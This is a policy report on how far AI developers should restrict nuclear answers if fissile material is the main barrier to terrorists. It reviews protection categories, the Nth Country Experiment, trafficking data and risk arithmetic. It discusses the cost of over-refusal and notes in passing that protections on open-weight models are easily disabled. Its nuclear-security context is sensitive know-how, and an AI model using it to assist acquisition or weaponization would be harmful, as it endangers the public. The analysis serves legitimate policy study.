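# How much AI developers should restrict nuclear information if fissile material is the binding barrier

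## Fissile material, nuclear knowledge and the limits AI developers set

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of general-purpose AI models limit what their models tell users about nuclear weapons. The models explain how a reactor works and decline to help design a bomb. The right limit is less obvious for the large amount of physics, chemistry and engineering between those two cases.

Many nuclear security experts think the main obstacle for a would-be nuclear terrorist is obtaining highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the material a nuclear explosive needs, rather than knowledge. If they are right, it is unclear how much it helps for a model to refuse nuclear questions, and the people refused include teachers, reactor engineers, medical physicists and arms control analysts.

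### Fissile material

When the nucleus of a heavy atom splits, it releases energy and one or more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that a material is fissile if slow neutrons can split its nuclei, and that such a material can sustain a chain reaction under the right conditions. A reactor releases the energy slowly, while a bomb releases it all at once. *Nuclear 101*, by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguishes fissile materials from the cobalt and caesium that hospitals and industry use as radiation sources, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

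In security policy, "fissile material" has a narrower meaning, usually highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium, and it is used that way below. Friess, Kütt and colleagues describe how states make both in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. Each route starts from natural uranium, which is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment, typically in gas centrifuges, raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, HEU begins at 20 per cent, and weapon-grade uranium usually exceeds 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when the more common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until it is chemically separated in a step called reprocessing.

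The 20 per cent enrichment threshold is partly a convention. Friess and colleagues note that uranium enriched to somewhat less than 20 per cent could in theory be used in a weapon, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and most regulators treat 20 per cent as the point where uranium becomes directly usable. The convention may matter more in future, because designers of some small reactors want fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent.

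Both routes need large plants, heavy investment and expertise in many branches of engineering. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, add that the plants have "quite visible signatures", so other governments have a fair chance of noticing them. Few countries have such plants. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists significant enrichment facilities in 14 states in 2025, and in three of them (Argentina, Iran and Japan) no plant was clearly running. Reprocessing plants can take decades to open. Japan began building its Rokkasho plant in 1993, has repeatedly postponed the opening, and now plans to start in 2027.

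Fissile material is hard to make, but large stocks of it already exist. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Most of the HEU is in weapons or available for them, while most of the plutonium is civilian material or material that governments have promised to keep out of weapons. Someone who cannot make fissile material could in principle steal it from these stocks, which is why guarding them matters so much.

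How strictly governments guard the material depends on its type and quantity. The categories come from the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and a companion IAEA document, INFCIRC/225. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*, from Australia's foreign ministry, describes the two as the long-accepted international standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear activities, reproduces the categories in *Appendix M to Part 110* of its regulations. The categories for the materials that matter most here are as follows, with uranium measured by the weight of uranium-235 in it.

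| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |

Category I material gets the strictest protection. According to Lackner and Kara (2025), it is generally the material that could lead most directly to an improvised nuclear weapon. Their paper from a Vienna research centre, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, grew out of workshops with nuclear security experts and AI developers. The thresholds set the level of guarding and do not measure how much material a particular device would need. The plutonium threshold of 2 kg is about one part in 285,000 of the world's separated plutonium.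 Fuel that has been in a reactor may drop one category while its radiation is still high enough to endanger anyone who handles it.

### Explosives, dirty bombs and sabotage

*Meeting the Challenge*, a chapter of the 2004 book *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism*, distinguishes four kinds of nuclear terrorism: stealing and detonating a finished weapon, building a crude nuclear device from stolen or purchased fissile material, attacking a nuclear installation, and scattering radioactive material. A crude nuclear device is a simple explosive that a non-state group might try to build, but it would still produce a true nuclear detonation.

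A dirty bomb packs radioactive material around an ordinary explosive such as dynamite. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* puts the explosion of a nuclear bomb at millions of times the power. In most cases the dynamite would hurt more people than the radiation. The lasting effects would be fear, contaminated property and an expensive clean-up over a few blocks or miles. The two weapons also use different materials. Hospitals, laboratories and building sites hold radioactive sources under more than 22,000 US licences, though the vast majority of those materials would be of no use in a dirty bomb. The NRC describes uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the isotopes that make a nuclear explosion possible, as only mildly radioactive.

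Sabotage does not require stealing nuclear material. The NRC's *Radiological sabotage* (2007) defines it as a deliberate act against a nuclear plant or transport that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation. The fuel in a power reactor is too dilute to explode like a bomb, but a successful attack on its cooling systems could spread radiation far beyond the site. The National Academies record that sabotage caused the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium to shut down automatically in August 2014.

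The experts' claim about fissile material applies only to the crude nuclear device. Saboteurs and people building dirty bombs don't need to acquire HEU, so a developer could accept the claim completely and still have reasons to withhold help with sabotage or dirty bombs.

### General science, production and weaponization

Nuclear knowledge is also several things, and a limit that makes sense for one part may be pointless or costly for another.

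General nuclear science covers how fission works, how isotopes decay, how operators control a reactor and how shielding stops radiation. Universities teach it openly, and medicine and the power industry depend on it. Little of it is specific to weapons, although weapons rely on the same physics.

Production knowledge is knowledge of how to make fissile material, by enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* notes that the same materials, technology and expertise serve power stations and weapons, and that a country that can already enrich uranium can produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon within months. Because of this overlap, an engineer who asks about centrifuges may well be asking about reactor fuel.

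Weaponization knowledge is knowledge of how to turn fissile material into a working explosive. It has the fewest civilian uses, and governments classify much of it. How much a group would need depends on what it wants to build. Lackner and Kara think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state actor, but that such an actor might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public. That possibility makes guarding fissile material more urgent and casts some doubt on how much a developer can achieve by keeping the same information out of a model's answers.

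These bodies of knowledge overlap. Calculating how neutrons multiply in a lump of metal is a classroom exercise, a safety check in a fuel plant and a step in weapon design. Information about how a particular site stores and protects its material falls outside all of them. It is more about security than nuclear science, but it could be the most useful information of all to a group that has to steal its material.

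### Groups that must steal and states that can build

A non-state group has no enrichment plant or reactor and is unlikely to be able to build either undetected. It has to steal fissile material, buy it, or find an official willing to hand it over. *Meeting the Challenge* raised the possibility that sympathisers inside Pakistan's nuclear establishment might help such a group, and that North Korea might sell to one. Lackner and Kara call access to material the main bottleneck for non-state groups. This report calls it the binding barrier, meaning the step whose difficulty most limits success. While that step remains difficult, making the others easier is said to change little.

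Material is less of a barrier for states. Every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce material for weapons, according to Friess and colleagues. A state's difficulties are time, money, engineering and the risk of discovery. Iran, for example, enriched its own uranium. SIPRI reports, from IAEA figures, that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent grew from 274.8 kg in February 2025 to 408.6 kg in May. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that June and again in early 2026, and the condition of the plants is now uncertain. The argument that material is the binding barrier therefore applies to non-state groups, and a developer who relies on it has not yet addressed the risk of helping a state's engineers.

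The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons, a system it calls "safeguards". Safeguards cover only part of the world's fissile material. Of the 430 tonnes of plutonium that the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) counts as unavailable for weapons, 165 tonnes are under international safeguards or monitoring. Almost all of the world's highly enriched uranium (HEU) is under neither. Inspectors also do not prevent theft. The IAEA publishes guidance on physical protection, but each state guards its own sites.

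The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, runs the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and its nonproliferation programmes. Its staff know from classified work which details matter in a weapon, but AI companies mostly do not. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to test their models or decide what counts as a risk. The Forum also funded the workshops behind Lackner and Kara's paper. The NNSA has helped one company, Anthropic, build a tool that identifies worrying nuclear conversations.

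### How developers limit nuclear answers

AI companies often call their precautions "safeguards", which is also the term for the IAEA's inspections. "Model protections" is a better name because it avoids confusing the two. There are five main model protections.

- **Refusal.** The model declines to answer all or part of a request, usually because its developer trained it to. A partial refusal might explain the physics and leave out the engineering detail.
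- **Classifier.** A separate AI system reads the conversation and labels it as concerning or benign. The developer can then block the exchange or pass it to a person for review.
- **Training-data filtering.** The developer removes selected documents before training, so that the model has less chance to learn what they contain. The Frontier Model Forum calls its effectiveness an open research question.
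- **Account monitoring.** The developer looks for worrying patterns across a user's conversations over time, and can suspend the account or investigate further.
- **Verified access.** The developer checks who a user is and why they are asking, and loosens the limits for those who pass. A fuel engineer at a national laboratory would be an obvious candidate.

Any of these protections may miss a dangerous request, or may block a legitimate one that resembles it, an error called over-refusal. A question about plutonium chemistry could come from a student, a waste engineer or a safeguards inspector, and the wording alone may not show which.

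A developer's ability to restrict nuclear information also depends on how it releases its model. When users reach a model through the developer's own service, the developer can run a classifier and monitor accounts. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy on their own machines. Lackner and Kara warn that a malicious user can easily disable the protections on such open-weight models. Filtering the training data is a partial exception, because the gaps it leaves in the model's knowledge are in the weights themselves.

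### The question and the main answers to it

Whether fissile material is the binding barrier for a terrorist group is open to dispute, and even if it is, that does not settle how tightly AI developers should limit nuclear answers. The benefit of a limit depends on uplift, and its drawbacks depend on who else asks the same questions. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success that a model gives beyond books, the internet and other tools.

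Some people think developers should withhold nuclear detail broadly, even if their models then refuse many harmless questions. They argue that a nuclear detonation in a city would be so destructive that even a slight reduction in its probability justifies those refusals, and that the guards on fissile material may one day fail somewhere.

Others would restrict only a few topics and answer freely on the rest. They differ on which topics to restrict, with candidates including weaponization detail and help with theft or smuggling. Lackner and Kara ask developers to keep their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive matters, such as a facility's layout or exploitable weaknesses. They expect most of the remaining work to fall on the nuclear security community, since no developer can foresee every way of misusing a model against every site.

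A third view is that effort should go mainly into material security, which means guarding, counting, consolidating and eliminating fissile material. The Frontier Model Forum leans towards this view. It suggests that because the main bottleneck is access to material rather than hazardous knowledge, stress-testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the capabilities of AI models. The policy long predates these models. In 2004, *Meeting the Challenge* urged the United States to put highly enriched uranium (HEU) first, and to work towards a world in which fewer countries hold it, at fewer facilities, and in fewer places within each facility.

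## Whether fissile material is the binding barrier for a terrorist group

The claim that fissile material is the binding barrier means that a non-state group cannot make HEU or plutonium and would find it very hard to steal or buy enough. It also means that a group which did get enough would have a fair chance of turning it into a crude nuclear device. Hardly anyone disputes that the material is hard to get, and the disagreement is mostly about how hard it would be to build a device with it.

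Few analysts expect a terrorist group to make its own fissile material. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington, ranks that as the hardest and least likely of four routes to a terrorist bomb, and Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, call it virtually inconceivable. Bunn and Wier cite a US Defense Department estimate that producing the material accounts for 90 per cent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. That estimate describes a state that starts from nothing. A group that steals the material skips production, so the estimate doesn't show whether stealing the material is harder than building the bomb.

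### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence about building a weapon comes from an exercise that the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory ran at Livermore, California, between 1964 and 1967. France had become the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960, and American officials had begun to worry about which unknown "Nth" country might be next. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could design one from unclassified sources.

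The fullest public account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified US records. The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished physics doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. They communicated with their oversight committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track.

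Dobson and Selden chose a plutonium weapon, partly because it was a more interesting problem, although they thought a uranium one would have taken much less time. Two critics of the experiment remarked that a government in a hurry might not choose plutonium for that reason. The final design took about three person-years of work. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon from open sources.

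However, nobody built anything, and the experiment assumed the fissile material was available. Its imaginary country had a reactor, processing plants, explosives plants and fabrication shops. The report estimated that the plutonium facilities would cost about $60 million, plus roughly $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, and that plutonium production would be the weapon's main expense. The physicists also had years to work without fear of arrest. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

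The experiment is therefore good evidence that published knowledge was already enough to design a nuclear weapon on paper sixty years ago, at least for very able people. It is much weaker evidence about a terrorist group's chances of building one. Asked about terrorists after the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought it was possible for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

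The US Department of Energy still withholds most of the report, including the list of unclassified publications the physicists used. The National Security Archive has appealed against some of the deletions, but it accepts that design information deserves special protection. The Archive also calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation, so a person can hold that view without thinking design information is harmless.

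### Official studies and the case made by Bunn and Wier

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, reviewed the classified evidence on whether terrorists could build a bomb if they had fissile material. It found that a small group with no access to classified literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device". The group would need at least one person who could understand the technical literature in several fields and one versatile technician. The equipment would cost well under a million dollars.

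In *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987), J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and four co-authors also concluded that terrorists could, but attached more conditions. They thought a group would need at least three or four specialists, and quite possibly more, with skills that people who can raid a plant or hijack a shipment do not usually have. Bunn and Wier consider the paper perhaps the most authoritative unclassified treatment of the question, partly because the five co-authors held a range of views and had to negotiate the wording.

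Later writers tend to cite Bunn and Wier's own paper, which mainly responds to an argument based on Iraq's failure to build a bomb. The German analyst Karl-Heinz Kamp had pointed out in 1998 that countries with vast resources had tried and failed to build a nuclear weapon, and asked why a small terrorist group should do better. Bunn and Wier reply that Iraq spent its billions on producing fissile material, which a group with stolen material would not need to do. A state also wants weapons that are safe, reliable and efficient enough for a missile or a fighter aircraft. A terrorist group might settle for a single device that met none of those requirements and move it by truck or boat.

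They also describe practical demonstrations. In one, Senator Joseph Biden asked the three US weapons laboratories whether terrorists who had the nuclear material could make a crude bomb. The laboratories said yes, and a few months later they brought a device they had built to a secure Senate hearing room. Everything in it except the nuclear material came from legal commercial suppliers. This is strong evidence that the other components are available, but weaker evidence that terrorists would have the skill to assemble them, since the builders worked for laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

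Bunn and Wier rank a nuclear attack among the most difficult missions a terrorist group could attempt, but they see "few grounds for confidence" that a group with enough material would fail. This conclusion is more guarded than the paper's reputation suggests, because it does not say that such a group would probably succeed.

Two other American nuclear scientists, Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis, reached a similar view in the same year. *No Real Terror A Bomb Threat* (Waterman, 2006), written for the news agency UPI, reports their estimate that a team with HEU, industrial equipment and the right engineering skills could build a crude weapon inside the United States for less than $10 million. They did not think this would be easy or cheap, and they too said getting enough material was the most important obstacle.

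### Skill that people learn only by practice

These studies are mostly about whether a group could find and understand the necessary information. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that such information is only part of what weapon builders know. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by working alongside those who already have it and cannot fully write down. They suggested that if all the designers stopped work without training successors, the world could lose much of its ability to make nuclear weapons, even if the documents survived.

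As the National Security Archive summarises the argument, weapon design depends on judgement shared within a community, where senior colleagues check the proposals of junior ones. Practical skill in electronics and explosives matters too. Frank edited the Nth Country study, which is often used to show that published information is enough, but he made a similar point when he presented its results. He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about fission weapons, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

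The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Dobson and Selden produced only a design, and much of the tacit skill lies in building a weapon and judging whether it will work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote about state arsenals, whose designers must vouch for weapons that may be stored for decades. A group that wanted only one crude device would need less of this skill, but it would still need some. Stephen Younger, who once led nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, objects to calling even the simplest design easy, because ordinary engineering choices can determine whether it works. An AI model that coached its user through practical problems might supply some of the missing skill, though text is worst at conveying the part that comes from hands-on experience.

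The history of terrorist weapons programmes gives some support to this argument. Bunn and Wier describe al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, as the two most capable and best-financed groups to have pursued nuclear weapons. Neither appears to have assembled the capabilities it needed. Aum had money and trained scientists, and it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it looked for uranium. It would still have had to enrich any natural uranium it found, and it never came close to obtaining fissile material. It focused mainly on chemical and biological weapons instead.

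Aum's nuclear failure fits the view that material is the barrier, but it doesn't show what the cult would have done with HEU. Al Qaeda's attempt to make nerve gas is better evidence about skill, because nerve gas doesn't require an ingredient that governments keep under armed guard. Al Qaeda concluded that trying to make it with its own expertise had been "a waste of effort and money". But the CIA judged in November 2001 that there was a real possibility of al Qaeda developing a crude nuclear device. Bunn and Wier grant that many of its recruits had little technical training, but they note that several of its leaders were technically literate and that it might recruit others.

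### Many steps that must all succeed

Michael Levi and John Mueller question the search for a single decisive barrier. In *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), Levi treats a plot as a series of tasks in which a group must find material, get it out, move it, recruit people, build and deliver the device, and keep the project secret. Imperfect defences at each stage can still form a strong system, because a plot has to get past all of them. He also criticises planning only against flawless terrorists, since real groups make mistakes and some may drop a project that is likely to end in failure or arrest.

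Mueller is more sceptical of the threat as a whole. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he breaks the task into about twenty steps and multiplies the chances of success:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

A group with an even chance at each of Mueller's steps would succeed about once in a million tries, or about once in 3.5 billion if the chance at each step were one in three. Mueller considers even chances generous to the terrorists. Most of his steps concern people and organisation more than physics.

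The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on how many steps one lists and what one assumes about each. The steps are also related. A group disciplined enough to obtain HEU without detection is probably better than average at recruiting engineers and keeping secrets. If such a group was certain to complete ten of the twenty steps and had even chances at the other ten, its chance of success would be about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than before. Groups can also repeat some steps after failing, although an arrest usually ends the attempt.

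Bunn used the same kind of arithmetic as Mueller but reached a much higher estimate. His model of nuclear terrorism, published in the same 2006 journal issue as his paper with Wier, gave an illustrative 29 per cent chance of an attack over a decade. He allowed for several groups and repeated attempts, and assumed much higher chances of success at each stage than Mueller did, though neither could measure those chances.

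The review essay *Nuclear Terrorism* is more mildly sceptical. It discusses *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism* and a book by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, and says the threat of terrorists acquiring material and building a device is "greatly exaggerated" in both, but insists that nobody should dismiss it.

### What each author means by a crude device

The authors disagree partly because they are judging different tasks. The table compares where each one sees the main difficulty and what kind of weapon each has in mind.

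| Source | Main difficulty | Weapon considered |
|---|---|---|
| Nth Country report | Producing plutonium, by cost | A small state's weapon, for an aircraft or truck |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Not ranked; assumes the group has material | A crude device made by a very small group |
| Mark and co-authors | Assembling a team with the right skills | A crude device made by newcomers to weapons work |
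| Bunn and Wier | Getting the material | One unsafe and unreliable device |
| Zimmerman and Lewis | Getting enough material | A crude device built inside the United States |
| MacKenzie and Spinardi | Practical skill and shared judgement | The tested weapons of states |
| Levi | No single step | A terrorist bomb, including delivery |
| Mueller | Completing every step | A terrorist bomb, including delivery |

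"Crude" has no agreed threshold for how large or how likely the explosion must be. Bunn and Wier include a device that might not work properly, while a 1998 US Defense Department report that they quote uses a higher standard, a "significant nuclear yield". A terrorist group might be able to build a device with some chance of exploding, but Levi's point about the fear of failure suggests that its leaders might not stake years of work and their own safety on that chance. A group that insists on reliability faces a harder engineering problem than most official studies examined.

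The same ambiguity helps explain an apparent tension in the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). Its committee spent 18 months on the subject and saw classified evidence. The report states that weapons, fissile material and weapons design expertise are all "almost entirely controlled by state actors". Elsewhere it says, tentatively, that with ready-made HEU, the scientific expertise for a crude device "may be within the reach" of a determined group. Both statements can be true if states control the expertise needed for good weapons, while the lesser expertise needed for a crude one is more widely available.

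### The record of theft and smuggling

If fissile material is the barrier, it matters how often the barrier has failed. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing, turned up in the wrong place or been offered for illegal sale. The newest figures, released in March 2026, cover 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA classes 359 of them as confirmed or likely cases of material connected with trafficking or malicious use. It could not determine the intent behind another 1,120, and thinks the remaining 3,147 probably had no such connection.

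Very few of these incidents involved material for a bomb. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only about 14 per cent involved nuclear material of any kind, a category that includes natural uranium. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry, laboratories and hospitals, which thieves may take for their resale or scrap value, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Its finding that almost 55 per cent of 730 thefts and attempted thefts happened in transit is therefore mostly about such sources, and is not evidence that thieves regularly rob shipments of HEU.

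States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of earlier events. The IAEA (2025) considered only three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. Incidents involving nuclear material continue to decline, and confirmed trafficking is usually opportunistic, small in scale and done for money.

NTI's *Illicit Trafficking* counts nearly 20 known cases of unauthorised possession of HEU or plutonium, involving almost 20 kg in total, 98 per cent of it HEU. No case involved enough for a nuclear bomb. The average was about 1 kg, well below the 5 kg at which HEU enters Category I, although several cases reached kilogram quantities. NTI finds that such seizures have become less common since the 1990s.

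Some early cases in this trade were haphazard. In 1992 Russian police arrested an engineer on suspicion of stealing equipment from the Luch nuclear facility and found that he had also taken nuclear material. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, he had no particular buyer and was trying to find out whether a market existed. A court gave him three years' probation. The following year Lithuanian authorities recovered 4.4 tons of beryllium, an industrial metal. Some of it was contaminated with about 0.1 kg of HEU, but the authorities found no evidence that the people involved knew about the uranium.

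This record suggests that sellers and terrorist buyers have rarely found each other. Insiders have also removed weapons-usable material from guarded sites, so the barrier depends on the guards and accounting at each site. The National Academies committee similarly says that a terrorist nuclear attack would require a state's complicity, a failure of its controls or the failure of the state itself.

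The database is a poor guide to undetected cases. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. NTI's *Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* points out that countries vary widely in what they report to the IAEA, and that no treaty obliges them to report even the loss of the most dangerous radioactive sources. HEU is also hard to detect at a border because it is only weakly radioactive. When the IAEA had documented 18 confirmed seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium, Bunn and Wier asked how many thefts had gone undetected, and twenty years later there is still not enough public evidence to say.

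### How confident one can be

As far as the public record shows, no terrorist group has ever held enough fissile material for a bomb, so nobody has observed one trying to build a device with it. The absence of an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If Bunn's illustrative estimate of 29 per cent per decade were right and stayed constant, the chance of two decades without an attack would still be about one in two (0.71 × 0.71). The absence of an attack since 2006 is therefore compatible with both his estimate and Mueller's.

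Expert agreement is also slightly weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests. Lackner and Kara cite Bunn and Wier when they call access to material the main bottleneck, and the Frontier Model Forum repeats the point after running workshops with Lackner and Kara's research centre. Bunn and Wier relied on government studies from 1977 to 1998. Much of what AI developers have heard on this subject therefore goes back to one body of American work, parts of it classified. That work may well be right, but the recent statements don't independently confirm it.

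A non-state group, unlike some states, almost certainly cannot make its own fissile material or produce a nuclear explosion without it, however much the group knows about weaponization. Obtaining enough material is probably the hardest single step. How a group would fare after that is very uncertain. The official studies support taking the possibility of success seriously, but the evidence on tacit skill and organisation gives reasons to expect many such projects to fail.

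The premise is therefore strongest for a group that has no material and no prospect of getting any. It is much weaker for a group that has some, because its remaining obstacles would be skills and knowledge, which are secondary under the premise. The two barriers may also be linked, since a group that believes it could finish a bomb has more reason to try to steal the material for one. The National Academies committee foresees no imminent attack with a nuclear device, but it worries that the technical information available online could encourage groups to seek nuclear material.

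## What the barrier implies for the value of refusals

If a terrorist group's hardest task is getting fissile material, what an AI model tells people about nuclear weapons may seem to matter little.

1. Fissile material is the binding barrier for a terrorist group.
2. The knowledge a group would need to design a crude nuclear device is already public.
3. A refusal withholds only knowledge.
4. Refusals therefore buy little safety, and developers should loosen them.

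The last step also assumes that refusals have a downside. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* accepts this, since an overcautious system might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to making the whole argument when it suggests focusing more on the defences of nuclear sites than on the capabilities of AI models. But that is advice about where most of the effort should go, and the Forum still counts classifiers and removing information from models among the possible defences.

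### How well the premises hold

The claim that fissile material is the binding barrier holds best for a group that has none. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) go further in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, saying that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could build nuclear weapons. They mention this in passing, in a paper about biology, and it fits Bunn and Wier's conclusions only if Lewis and colleagues had in mind a group that must make its own material.

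The Nth Country Experiment supports the claim that design knowledge is public, at least for people with doctorates in physics. Whether public information is harmless to repeat depends on who is looking for it. According to Lewis and colleagues, easily found information can circulate freely if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they will find it anyway, but if they are many and unsophisticated, most may not find even this information without help.

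Would-be nuclear terrorists appear to be few. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, put the number of groups with both the interest and some chance of success at one or two. That supports the argument for loosening restrictions on nuclear information. However, Bunn counted only groups that were already capable, and an AI model that explains difficult material to anyone could add to their number.

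Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection to nuclear classifiers. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI*, she considers a classifier moot if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good reply to the worry that a model might leak secrets, but a weaker one to the worry that unsophisticated users might benefit from having public facts collected, explained and corrected.

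The claim that refusals withhold only knowledge is the weakest of the premises, because some knowledge helps people get fissile material rather than build a bomb. The nuclear security experts and AI developers whom Lackner and Kara consulted generally expected AI models to help attackers most in choosing a target and planning an attack. Regulatory filings and court records already describe civilian nuclear sites in detail, but they are too extensive and technical for most people to use without a machine. Some of the experts questioned how much the newest models add, because earlier software could already sift large amounts of data. Still, a refusal to help plan a theft protects the material itself, so anyone who believes that material is the binding barrier has a particular reason to want that refusal.

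The argument therefore applies only to refusals about nuclear science and weaponization, and needs some care even there. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can substitute for other resources. A group short of skilled people may therefore gain more from it than a well-staffed one, but weaponization knowledge cannot replace plutonium for either group.

### A strict bottleneck and a chain

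How much refusals on those subjects are worth depends on what "binding" means. In a strict bottleneck, the scarcest ingredient alone fixes the result. Let M be 1 if a group has enough material and 0 if it does not, and let K be 1 if the group could turn that material into a working device and 0 if it could not. Then

outcome = min(M, K)

If a group has no fissile material, M is 0, so the outcome is 0 whatever the value of K. Even if a model taught the group everything about weapons, the outcome would not change. Every known terrorist group so far has lacked fissile material.

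But a developer has to set its limits before it knows which groups will get material. It can only work with probabilities, and the probability that M and K are both 1 is the chance of getting material multiplied by the chance of making it work once the group has it. The same bottleneck, seen by someone who doesn't know the future, becomes a chain:

risk per year = attempts per year × chance of getting material × chance of making it work

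Suppose there is one attempt a year, with a 0.001 chance of getting material and a 0.2 chance of making it work. These numbers are invented only to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | Chance of getting material | Chance of making it work | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) |
| Building becomes twice as likely to succeed | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) |
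| Material becomes twice as easy to get | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.0004 (1 in 2,500) |
| Building always succeeds | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) |
| Every attempt gets material | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 (1 in 5) |

Because the probabilities are multiplied, doubling the chance of making the device work doubles the risk, just as doubling the chance of getting material does, even though material is the binding barrier. But the chance of getting material has more room to rise. It could increase a thousandfold, while the chance of making the device work is already 0.2 and can increase at most fivefold.

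In this example, weaponization help could add at most 0.0008 to the annual risk, while a complete loss of control over fissile material would add almost 0.2. That is a good reason to worry more about the security of fissile material than about chatbots. Refusals still have value, though, because a policy that kept the chance of making the device work from doubling would leave the risk at half what it would otherwise have been.

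A small probability can also matter when the harm is very large. Bunn put the cost of a terrorist nuclear attack at $4 trillion. Using that figure and the invented probabilities, a policy that kept the last factor at 0.2 rather than 0.22 would prevent an expected loss of $80 million a year (0.00002 × $4 trillion). Russia Matters' *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* argues that even a small probability of such an attack justifies urgent action. But the size of the harm doesn't determine which action to take. Refusals prevent none of the expected loss if they leave the last factor unchanged because the group finds the same facts elsewhere.

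Refusals may also have little effect on that factor because it describes only groups that have already obtained material. Such a group has probably defeated guards or recruited an insider, so it is likely to be more capable and better connected than the average person who asks a model about bombs, and would need the model's help less.

### The same chain with Bunn's numbers

Bunn's model has the same structure, with an extra factor for delivering the bomb. His example assumes 0.6 attempts a year, a 0.4 chance of turning the stolen items into a working weapon and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. For the chance of getting material he considers theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on the black market and a gift from a state. He multiplies the chance that a group tries each route by the chance that the route works:

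0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2

In Bunn's model, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, which produces a 29 per cent chance of an attack over ten years. Bunn notes that this probability of success is proportional to each of these main factors.

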